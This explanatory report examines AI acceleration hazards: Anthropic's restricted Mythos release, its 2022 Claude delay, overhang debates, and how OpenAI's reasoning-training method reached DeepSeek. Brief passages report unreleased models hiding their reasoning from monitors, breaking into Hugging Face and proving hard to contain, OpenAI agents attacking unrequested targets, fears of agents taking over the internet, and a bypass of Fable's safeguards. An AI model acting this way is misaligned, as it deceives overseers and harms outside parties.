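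Some defenders worked at that speed. In three weeks, companies using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code, or about 700 a week. The counts are not strictly comparable, since the 75 covers only serious flaws, but Anthropic says much of the difference arises because open-source repairs depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. More maintainers might therefore protect users better than a few more months of secrecy would. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic later offered $35 million in credits to groups that help maintainers, including groups that automate patching.

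A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Starting from a fix is easier than finding the flaw unaided, so this does not prove that GLM 5.3 had matched Mythos Preview, but it means software makers can no longer count on users being safe between the publication of a fix and its delivery.

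### From fifty partners to three tiers

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company forecast that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than it could select individually. It also said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

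A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Within days Amazon told US officials about a way round the safeguards that could expose the model's hacking abilities. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and Mythos and imposed export controls, and the company took both models offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic later restored access. With the general release, Anthropic itself had ended the restriction nine weeks after the April announcement, well before open-weight models could have made it pointless. From then on it relied mainly on the safeguards.

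On 6 October Anthropic replaced the partner list with a three-tier verification programme. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and the Glasswing partners moved into the one called Specialized Access. The programme resembles IBBIS's tiers of toxin data, except that applicants receive a working tool and Anthropic can add new models to the programme. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, adopted a similar restriction in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity and initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

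### The use that continued inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of Project Glasswing. The company first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems. The project's partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, but Anthropic's researchers used it to build better AI.

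In March the company polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true figure was probably somewhat lower. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

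Four times the output does not mean four times the progress. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and each extra hour of work tends to yield less than the one before. In the system card, Anthropic estimates that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, and that reaching two would take roughly ten times the productivity gain its staff reported, or about 40-fold. Those numbers allow a rough calculation. If progress grows as a fixed power *e* of researchers' output, then

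40^e = 2, so e ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3.

On this reading, Anthropic's research was moving about 30% faster than it would have without AI. A year at that speed would put the research three and a half months further ahead. Earlier models supplied some of the gain, since the staff compared Mythos Preview with no AI at all. If Mythos Preview supplied only a third of it, a year of use would still put the research about five weeks ahead, compared with two weeks for the hypothetical trick that made models 10% cheaper to train.

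The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic looked into early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. But it was also less confident than for any earlier model in concluding that the model fell short of doubling the pace of progress. Either way, withholding the model from the public did not reduce Anthropic's gain, and it denied rivals the same help. Google and Microsoft also develop AI, but as partners they had agreed to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity.

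Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 made this difference explicit. When outsiders tried to use the model for frontier AI development, safeguards switched them to a weaker one, at first without notice. After complaints, the company made the switch visible, Fortune (2026) reported. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule: the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier development, while everyone else may. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But a rival with access to the best model could improve its own until it overtook the leader, and outsiders would struggle to check that the leader was keeping its promise. Howard's rule would still at least slow the leading company, whereas Anthropic's restriction slowed only the others.

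### Should future models stay inside?

In August Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared stronger than Mythos. It had no plan to release the system but was not slowing its development work in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By late November, keeping models internal had become a possible policy for frontier models in general. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources who knew of debates at the two companies, reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models, which had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some people proposed reserving future frontier models for internal use, so that companies could sell products for business, science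 and mathematics without giving customers the models.

Using a model only internally would keep it away from criminals, but much of the employees' fear was about the models' own behaviour. Some sources described models that hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it. Unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so they had harmed outsiders before any release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

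Slower releases would give defenders more time, but they would not slow the research a company does with its unreleased models. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the main training run of a recent model to allow more security work, and some insiders wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Those measures would hold back the developer as well as its customers.

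## Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, and whether faster AI progress is a harm

Anthropic had held a model back once before Mythos Preview. In 2022 it built the first version of its chatbot Claude, months before the public had seen anything similar, and decided not to release it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because criminals could have used it to attack computers, but it held back Claude because it worried that other AI companies might respond to a release by rushing out more powerful systems. Companies rarely give up a product because of an acceleration hazard, and the decision makes sense only if faster AI progress does harm.

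### How long Anthropic waited

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, dates Amodei's decision to the summer, when the training had just finished and the company had about 50 employees. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, on 30 November. Anthropic gave some outsiders access to Claude in a closed trial, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*, and opened it to the public on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2026). This was about six and a half months after Amodei's decision and up to a year after the training.

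In "Core views", published six days before launching Claude, Anthropic explained that it was now deploying the chatbot because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A chatbot close to ChatGPT would teach competitors little about what was possible, unlike one far ahead of anything on the market.

The same document set out what research the company would publish. Anthropic generally kept "capabilities" research private because it did not want to speed up AI progress. This was work that makes AI better at tasks in general, such as more efficient language models or better learning algorithms. It was also careful about demonstrating new abilities, even without a paper. It was more willing to publish research on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and on checking whether that training works, because it wanted other developers to adopt those methods.

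Keeping capabilities research secret also benefited Anthropic commercially, but holding back Claude was expensive. Perrigo writes that it probably cost the company billions of dollars, and Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" on a podcast. The delay is therefore much better evidence of a safety motive than the unpublished research is.

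Amodei told both Perrigo and the podcast's host that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race. Anthropic was less direct in its 2023 document, where it gave safety research as the reason for holding Claude back and warned separately that rapid progress may trigger competitive races. These explanations are consistent, but Anthropic gave all of them after ChatGPT's success had shown what a release could set off.

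### What the delay achieved

The race began even though Anthropic had held Claude back. OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023 along with some chatbots. Its executives changed the plan partly because they feared that rivals would release chatbots first, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. They revived an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, their 2020 language model, and staff had about two weeks to get it ready, Inside Retail reports. OpenAI released this substitute for Claude three months after Amodei's decision. Several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 before they left OpenAI. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, criticizes them for that work, which it considers a cause of the race they later tried to avoid.

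Suppose that releasing Claude would have started the same rush as ChatGPT did. Holding it back for three months would have delayed advanced AI only by the extra progress the rush would have produced, because research continued in the meantime. If a rush makes progress 5% faster, three months without one delays advanced AI by about five days. At 20% faster, the delay is about 18 days, a little more than the two weeks at stake in the invented training trick. The three and a half months between ChatGPT's release and Claude's probably delayed advanced AI even less, since ChatGPT had already shown everyone what a chatbot could do.

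Some people in AI safety have speculated that, despite the delay, OpenAI's staff may have seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and hurried because of it. One person who suggested this gave it only about a 30% chance. If so, Claude created an idea hazard before Anthropic released it.

Anthropic did get some use out of the delay. It argued in "Core views" that some safety methods work only on large models, and it had such a model to itself for several months. ChatGPT also unintentionally helped safety by alerting regulators to risks that Amodei had worried about for years. When Perrigo asked him in 2024 about the decision to wait, he said he suspected it had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

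Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A company that releases early wins customers and investors whether or not its rivals wait. If every company releases early, they all have less time to make their products safe. Anthropic was the only one to wait, so it lost customers and the race started anyway.

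### Does safety work need the time?

Even if the delay slowed AI progress a little, people disagree about whether that was good. Some think faster progress is harmful, some think it is beneficial, and others say it depends on when the progress happens or who gains the lead.

The argument that faster AI progress is harmful starts from the problem that, as Anthropic wrote in 2023, nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably. If such systems arrive before researchers have learned how, people may lose control of them, and each month of acceleration leaves researchers one month less to learn. A month before Anthropic's document, Conjecture had argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that anyone who puts the chance of a catastrophe from badly controlled AI above 10% should regard speeding up public progress as obviously bad, and should demand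 much stronger evidence than people usually offer before making an exception. Conjecture did not accept that others would do the work anyway as a good enough excuse.

More money and more researchers cannot fully replace lost time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stress that much of the research on AI risk is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. Doubling the number of researchers therefore does not halve the time.

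The usual reply is that researchers had little to show for their work before capable models existed. According to *AI pause will likely backfire*, people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, had nothing like a general intelligence to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. They wrote theory, argued philosophy and ran small experiments, and the essay claims that MIRI has since admitted that its efforts failed. If that is right, researchers can learn much faster with a strong model, and faster AI progress gives them one sooner.

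This is a good argument about laboratory research, but acceleration also leaves less time for lawmaking, regulation and public debate, which a stronger model does little to speed up.

### Is delay itself a harm?

Advanced AI may also save lives, so slowing it may mean that more people die. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If AI research brings such cures, delaying them by a year means a year's worth of patients die of diseases that could have been cured, and everyone else waits a year longer for the prosperity Amodei also expects.

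How much weight this argument deserves depends partly on ethics. People who care mainly about those alive today will find it powerful, because nearly all of those people will die of disease or old age unless medicine improves greatly. But anyone who gives future generations equal weight will accept a long delay for a small reduction in the chance of a permanent catastrophe. Facts about AI cannot settle that disagreement, though they can help determine how large the reduction would have to be to justify the delay.

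A company can slow the training of its next model and still let scientists use the current one, so medical research need not stop. Trials and factory building also limit how soon new drugs arrive, so a month's delay in frontier models may delay treatments by less than a month. The same limits make it less likely that faster AI progress would save many lives quickly.

An acceleration hazard is harder to judge than a misuse hazard because progress has benefits. Restricting the toxin data does patients almost no harm, but a better training method would improve every product built on the next model, including medical ones. Anyone arguing for withholding the method has to show that the extra time is worth more than those improvements.

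### The overhang argument

Some people who take AI risk seriously think that slowing down early could make things worse. If AI companies stopped training larger models for a while, chipmakers would keep making faster chips. When the companies started again, they could use all the spare chips at once, and AI would make a sudden jump that nobody was ready for. On this view, early progress is safer because it uses the chips as they arrive. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines an *overhang* as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and rules allowed it.

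According to AI Impacts, a limit on training would cause rapid progress later only if it ended suddenly or companies found a way around it, and if companies could then catch up with where they would have been. Training compute now grows fivefold a year, so companies that caught up completely after a two-year halt would jump to training runs 25 times as large. If they instead resumed at the old rate, there would be a two-year delay but no jump. AI Impacts expects something in between, partly because a company learns from each run how to manage a larger one.

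*Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay from August 2023, makes the case that a jump is unlikely because a halt would slow the supply of everything that AI companies buy. Chipmakers would invest less in research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. One reader replied with a calculation for a three-year halt, based on the claim that Nvidia's graphics chips had become four times as good in one generation:

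- Three more generations would make chips 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as good for the same money.
- Better software would supply at least another factor of 64.
- Budgets that doubled every year would supply a factor of 8.

The largest training run after the halt would then be 64 × 64 × 8 ≈ 32,800 times as large as the largest one before the halt. The reader added that Nvidia sold chips for video games long before it sold them for AI, and that companies would keep buying chips to run the models they already had.

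Whether the essay or its critic is right depends on which activities stop. The factor of 64 for software holds only if research continues at full speed, and the factor of 8 holds only if investors keep raising budgets for training runs even though those runs are banned. A ban on chip factories and research would leave little progress to catch up with. But governments are more likely to limit only the largest training runs, which would let chips and software keep improving.

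Even a real overhang does harm only if companies use it up quickly. The essay supposes that the last stretch before AI surpassed humans would take perhaps two years without a halt. If companies needed a year or more to catch up after a halt, safety researchers would lose less of that stretch than the size of the jump suggests.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the overhang argument altogether in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power to run could discover better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster AIs might soon follow, so using up the spare chips early would not prevent a sudden change. They add that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used the argument in 2023 to justify going as fast as possible, and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. New chips do not create an overhang if a company uses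 them at once, but Altman's purchases raised the level of AI that companies could reach, which removed much of the safety benefit he had claimed for going fast.

### Christiano's defence of work on RLHF

Paul Christiano made a version of the overhang argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method he helped develop at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that would be rated highly. Christiano wanted to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and some people in AI safety objected that the research had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems nearer.

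Christiano answered them in early 2023. He argued that other researchers would have developed RLHF once it became commercially valuable, and guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. He thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, then realised their mistake and invested in a hurry. He preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because companies that are already spending heavily have less room to speed up suddenly. He also expected most of the useful safety research to happen late, with models that come close to being dangerous. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of going slowly.

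He thought some ways of slowing AI were less futile than others. If researchers avoid an obvious idea such as RLHF, others can supply it within months when they need it. Delaying a chip factory has a more lasting effect, because factories take years to build and clever engineering cannot make up the lost time. He also agreed that, all else equal, safety researchers should choose topics that speed up AI as little as possible.

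Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed the size of the effect. He thought that RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had added roughly $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because its chat format was convenient and the public didn't know how good language models had already become. After they compared assumptions, Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen.

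Habryka also objected that ChatGPT drew large and less careful companies into the race, which he thought would make regulation harder. The overhang argument does not resolve this objection. Even if early progress makes later progress slower, as Christiano says it may, companies that have joined the race seldom leave it.

Anthropic's delay in 2022 supports part of Christiano's case. AI Impacts distinguishes between halting training and halting release, and Anthropic kept training, so it left no chips idle. But keeping Claude private helped leave the public with an outdated idea of what AI could do. ChatGPT corrected that idea in a few weeks, and investors rushed in.

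### When is extra time worth most?

Amodei's September 2026 essay bears on whether the effect of speed depends on timing, because he thinks the right answer about slowing AI changed between 2023 and 2026. He says that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when activists first called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from studying their safety, much as they would learn little about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He says researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and he believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

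He gives two reasons for the change. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet.

To see why the timing matters, suppose that models worth studying arrive in year 3 and models with critical abilities in year 5. The table shows how a one-year halt changes the time researchers have between the two.

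| | Models worth studying | Critical models | Time to study them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No halt** | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| **Halt before year 3, then progress at the old rate** | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| **Halt before year 3, then companies catch up fully by year 5** | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |
| **Halt after year 3, then progress at the old rate** | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 years |

An early halt never lengthens the time for studying capable models, and it shortens that time if there is an overhang. A late halt adds a full year, as long as companies do not catch up afterwards. This supports Amodei's distinction. But in the second row, governments still get an extra year to write laws and train inspectors, which they could have used in 2023. Much of Amodei's own plan depends on such work, since it calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits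 on speed, and for governments to negotiate with China.

The distinction also requires someone to recognise when to slow down. Anthropic's 2023 document warned that signs of an extremely dangerous situation "may be sudden and hard to spot". A company that waits for clear evidence may get it too late, and a company with products to sell has a reason to judge the evidence unclear. Amodei says pacing made little sense three years before he proposed it. By the time he did, he estimated that a dangerous group of agents might be less than a year away.

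His view in 2026 is in tension with his company's earlier choices. In 2022 Anthropic gave up billions of dollars to avoid starting a race, at a time when he now thinks slowing down would have achieved little. The two can be partly reconciled, because refusing to start a race is different from stopping one. A race can bring in new companies and make it harder for all of them to agree to slow down later, when he thinks slowing down matters most. If so, the 2022 delay was more useful for preserving the chance of a later agreement than for the few days it gained.

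On Amodei's view, the harm from publishing a new training method would depend as much on timing as on the method. Publishing one would have been fairly harmless in 2023 but a serious matter in 2026.

### Who gains the lead?

Others care less about the speed of progress than about who is in front. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the common objection that criticising AI companies will mostly discourage the careful ones, and the reckless ones will build advanced AI first. Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposing a full pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

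Anthropic's founders also had a more ambitious reason for wanting a careful company to lead. They believed that safety research needs access to the strongest models and that a successful careful company could get others to follow its example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Perrigo reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy after Anthropic introduced it.

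On this reasoning, the 2022 delay was a mistake, or at least had a serious downside. Inside Retail reports that Anthropic needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI, which set the pace throughout that time. Amodei had left OpenAI partly because he distrusted its leaders, according to one of Perrigo's sources. Publishing a training method also looks worse for a company in the lead than for one that is behind, since it gives the leader's advantage to everyone else.

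The argument's weakness is that every leader can use it. OpenAI's staff and officials in Beijing can each believe that they are the careful ones. If each of them speeds up to stop the others from leading, progress accelerates and the careful company has less time to be careful. The argument works only for someone who has good reason to trust one developer more than the rest, and a developer's opinion of itself is poor evidence that it deserves that trust.

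### When the leader asks everyone to slow down

By September 2026 Anthropic was ahead, so its calls for pacing met suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thought all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. He was especially doubtful about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He argued that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them, whereas evaluators invited by a company, and perhaps paid far less than its staff, will either be outmatched or end up applying for jobs there.

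A partial reply is that only the leading companies can slow the frontier, so a company in tenth place would give up nothing by proposing a slowdown and wouldn't achieve one. The leader has the most to give up, and its willingness to do so is the best evidence of its sincerity. In the September essay, however, Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, which was to admit evaluators. The limits on speed depended on agreements with other companies and governments. Anthropic did give something up when it delayed one training run for security work, though probably not much.

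In November Amodei conceded that, although the race to the top works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic had handled this tension imperfectly but that its record supported the strategy, and he said it had several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. A few weeks earlier Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had reached a similar verdict but was less satisfied. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that the company makes very good models and that this is "not entirely a good thing". He thought a company could be the best available choice and still fall short of what the situation requires.

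Harsher criticism came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories objected that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and concluded that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage, of dropping in February 2026 its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and that over 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week.

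The signatories do not all think that faster AI progress is harmful. The leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, signed, as did Connor Leahy, a co-founder of Conjecture. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They could agree because the statement is about trust. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Whether Anthropic should lead is a separate question from how fast AI should go, so someone who wants slower progress can still prefer Anthropic to its rivals.

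## From o1 to DeepSeek-R1: how long a training method stays secret

Anthropic keeps its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up AI progress, but keeping a method private slows other companies only until one of them finds it. OpenAI's reasoning models are an example of how long that can take. In mid-2023 its researchers found that they could train language models to reason through a problem before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI publicly demonstrated such a model without explaining how to make one. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published its own method along with a model that anyone could download.

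### How reasoning training works

A developer starts with a *pretrained model*, which has learned to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek had trained its own on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, then repeated four steps:

1. They gave the model a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task, and told it to write out its reasoning before answering.
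2. The model made 16 separate attempts at the question.
3. A program checked each attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earned a reward, and so did one in the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model so that attempts with above-average rewards became more likely and the others less likely.

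They ran this cycle 10,400 times with 32 questions each time, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. The algorithm judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

score = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model shifts strongly towards its few successes. If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a pretrained model that already gets some hard questions right.

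During training, DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Its written reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and try another approach when one failed, although the researchers had not set out to teach it to do either. The text was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so they added written examples and further rounds of training, and called the finished model R1.

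The outline of the method is simple, but some of the details are hard to get right. For example, one setting limits how far the model can change in a single training step. Setting it too low hurts performance, and setting it too high makes training unstable. A laboratory that didn't know such values would have to find them by experiment.

### A year and a half, or four months

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the discovery to mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow gave the first results that made him confident reasoning training would scale. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

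OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained only that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think productively. It left out the algorithm, the training data and how OpenAI checked answers, but it reported results. On the AIME, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems with one attempt at each, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. Two graphs showed o1's score rising with more training and with more time to think.

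Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI listed user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the rest. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of behavior such as manipulating a user. Monitoring works only if developers have not trained the model to make its reasoning look good. Pachocki describes monitoring as the main reason and says that preventing *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs, was secondary. These reasons are plausible but apply only to the reasoning text. Neither Pachocki nor the 2024 announcement gives a safety reason for withholding the training method, the information that would have helped other laboratories most.

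DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so OpenAI's lead time depends on the starting point:

- **From discovery:** about a year and a half after the first results in mid-2023.
- **From demonstration:** 130 days after o1-preview.

The first figure overstates how long the method stayed secret, because in mid-2023 OpenAI had a promising result but not a finished method. The second overstates how long DeepSeek took to get the method, since the company had to train R1 and write the paper before publishing. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, similarly said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years and that it then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic "in a few months".

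### Proof that it could be done

OpenAI's announcement created an idea hazard. Every other laboratory could learn from it that reinforcement learning on written reasoning worked, that more of this training worked better, and roughly how large the gains were. A research manager who had doubted the approach now had good reason to fund it.

The timing suggests that this mattered. No competitor showed a comparable model in the roughly fourteen months between OpenAI's first results and o1-preview, but several did soon afterwards. If reasoning training had been as easy to find as the invented training trick, which took other laboratories six months on average, any one laboratory would have had only a 10% chance of still lacking it after fourteen months (e^(−2 × 14/12) ≈ 0.10). If four were searching independently, the chance that all of them still lacked it would have been less than 1 in 10,000.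 Either reasoning training was harder to find than the trick, or another laboratory had found it and was also keeping it secret.

DeepSeek built R1 on the V3 model family, which it released only in December 2024. R1 may also have appeared in January because V3 was ready, in which case the release of o1-preview sped up DeepSeek's work less than one would infer from the 130-day gap.

### Parallel work

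Other laboratories were already close to the same method. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. After R1 appeared, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek's paper showed that the company had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 at almost the same time, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) reported. The blogger morluto dates both releases to 20 January, so neither company could have learned the method from the other's paper. According to a report that Longport republished, Moonshot had also released a mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning in November 2024. This was only about two months after o1-preview, so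 Moonshot had probably started work on it before o1-preview came out.

The companies also had a common reason to try reasoning training. Moonshot's paper opens with the problem that the text available for pretraining is limited. Laboratories that face this shortage and read the same published work will tend to try the same things. This is strong evidence that somebody would have found reasoning training without OpenAI's help, but weaker evidence about when, because both Chinese companies had seen o1-preview before they finished.

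### People who change jobs

An employee who moves to a competitor brings a sense of which ideas worked, even without copying any documents. For example, the founders of Anthropic who had worked on GPT-3 did not need OpenAI's papers to build something similar.

There is little public evidence that departing employees spread the method for reasoning training, and none that a former OpenAI employee took it to DeepSeek. Such a transfer is easier to imagine at Google or Anthropic, which hire from the same pool of researchers as OpenAI, but McGrew did not say how the method reached them. Both the employee and the new employer have reasons to keep such transfers quiet, so the lack of evidence does not show that they are rare. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) mentions that rumours of a model codenamed "Strawberry" circulated before the launch, but the codename would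 not have helped anyone train a similar model.

### Training on another model's answers

The most public accusation against DeepSeek was distillation. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train its own, but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025).

DeepSeek admits part of this in its paper. Guo and colleagues say they trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. The researchers deny intentionally adding such answers in the last phase of pretraining. R1 also went through peer review for *Nature*, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to the reviewers by clarifying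 what kinds of data it had used.

OpenAI's answers could have made V3 a better starting point, which matters because the method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek is less likely to have learned the training method from those answers. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so competitors could not simply copy it, and DeepSeek's algorithm rewarded right answers regardless of the reasoning. Chen could therefore be right about the independent discovery even if Sacks was right about the data.

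DeepSeek made distillation much easier for everyone else by publishing R1's weights and leaving its reasoning visible. Guo and colleagues trained several smaller models on R1's outputs and found that they reasoned better than before. A developer that couldn't afford to repeat the reinforcement learning could now get some of its benefit this way.

### GPT-3 spread more slowly

OpenAI was more open about GPT-3, which it described in May 2020, than about o1, but other developers took longer to match GPT-3 with a model they could share. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traced how nine such models spread. The closest parallel to R1 is OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3 and let approved researchers download.

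| | GPT-3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| **What OpenAI published** | Results and most details of the method | Results only |
| **What followed** | OPT-175B, from Meta | R1, from DeepSeek |
| **Time from announcement** | 23 months | 4 months |

If secrecy about methods were the main obstacle, the delays would be reversed. Cottier found that the cost of compute slowed others most, followed by the difficulty of hiring people who could train models of that size. He estimates that the final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million. Meta spent about $1.7 million on its copy two years later, partly because chips had improved. OpenAI's published settings helped much less. He estimates that knowing all of them would save about 8% of the compute needed for a copy.

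When DeepSeek began work on R1, it already had the expensive part: a strong pretrained model and a team that could train one. A company in that position mainly lacks the method, so withholding it can cause a real delay. But such companies are also the most able to find the method themselves.

Cottier's account of the leading laboratories supports the idea-hazard explanation. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3. They had not realized that such a large model would be so useful, and they went ahead once GPT-3 showed it. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but did not announce it for another year. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that made development easier, above free computing power and open-source training software.

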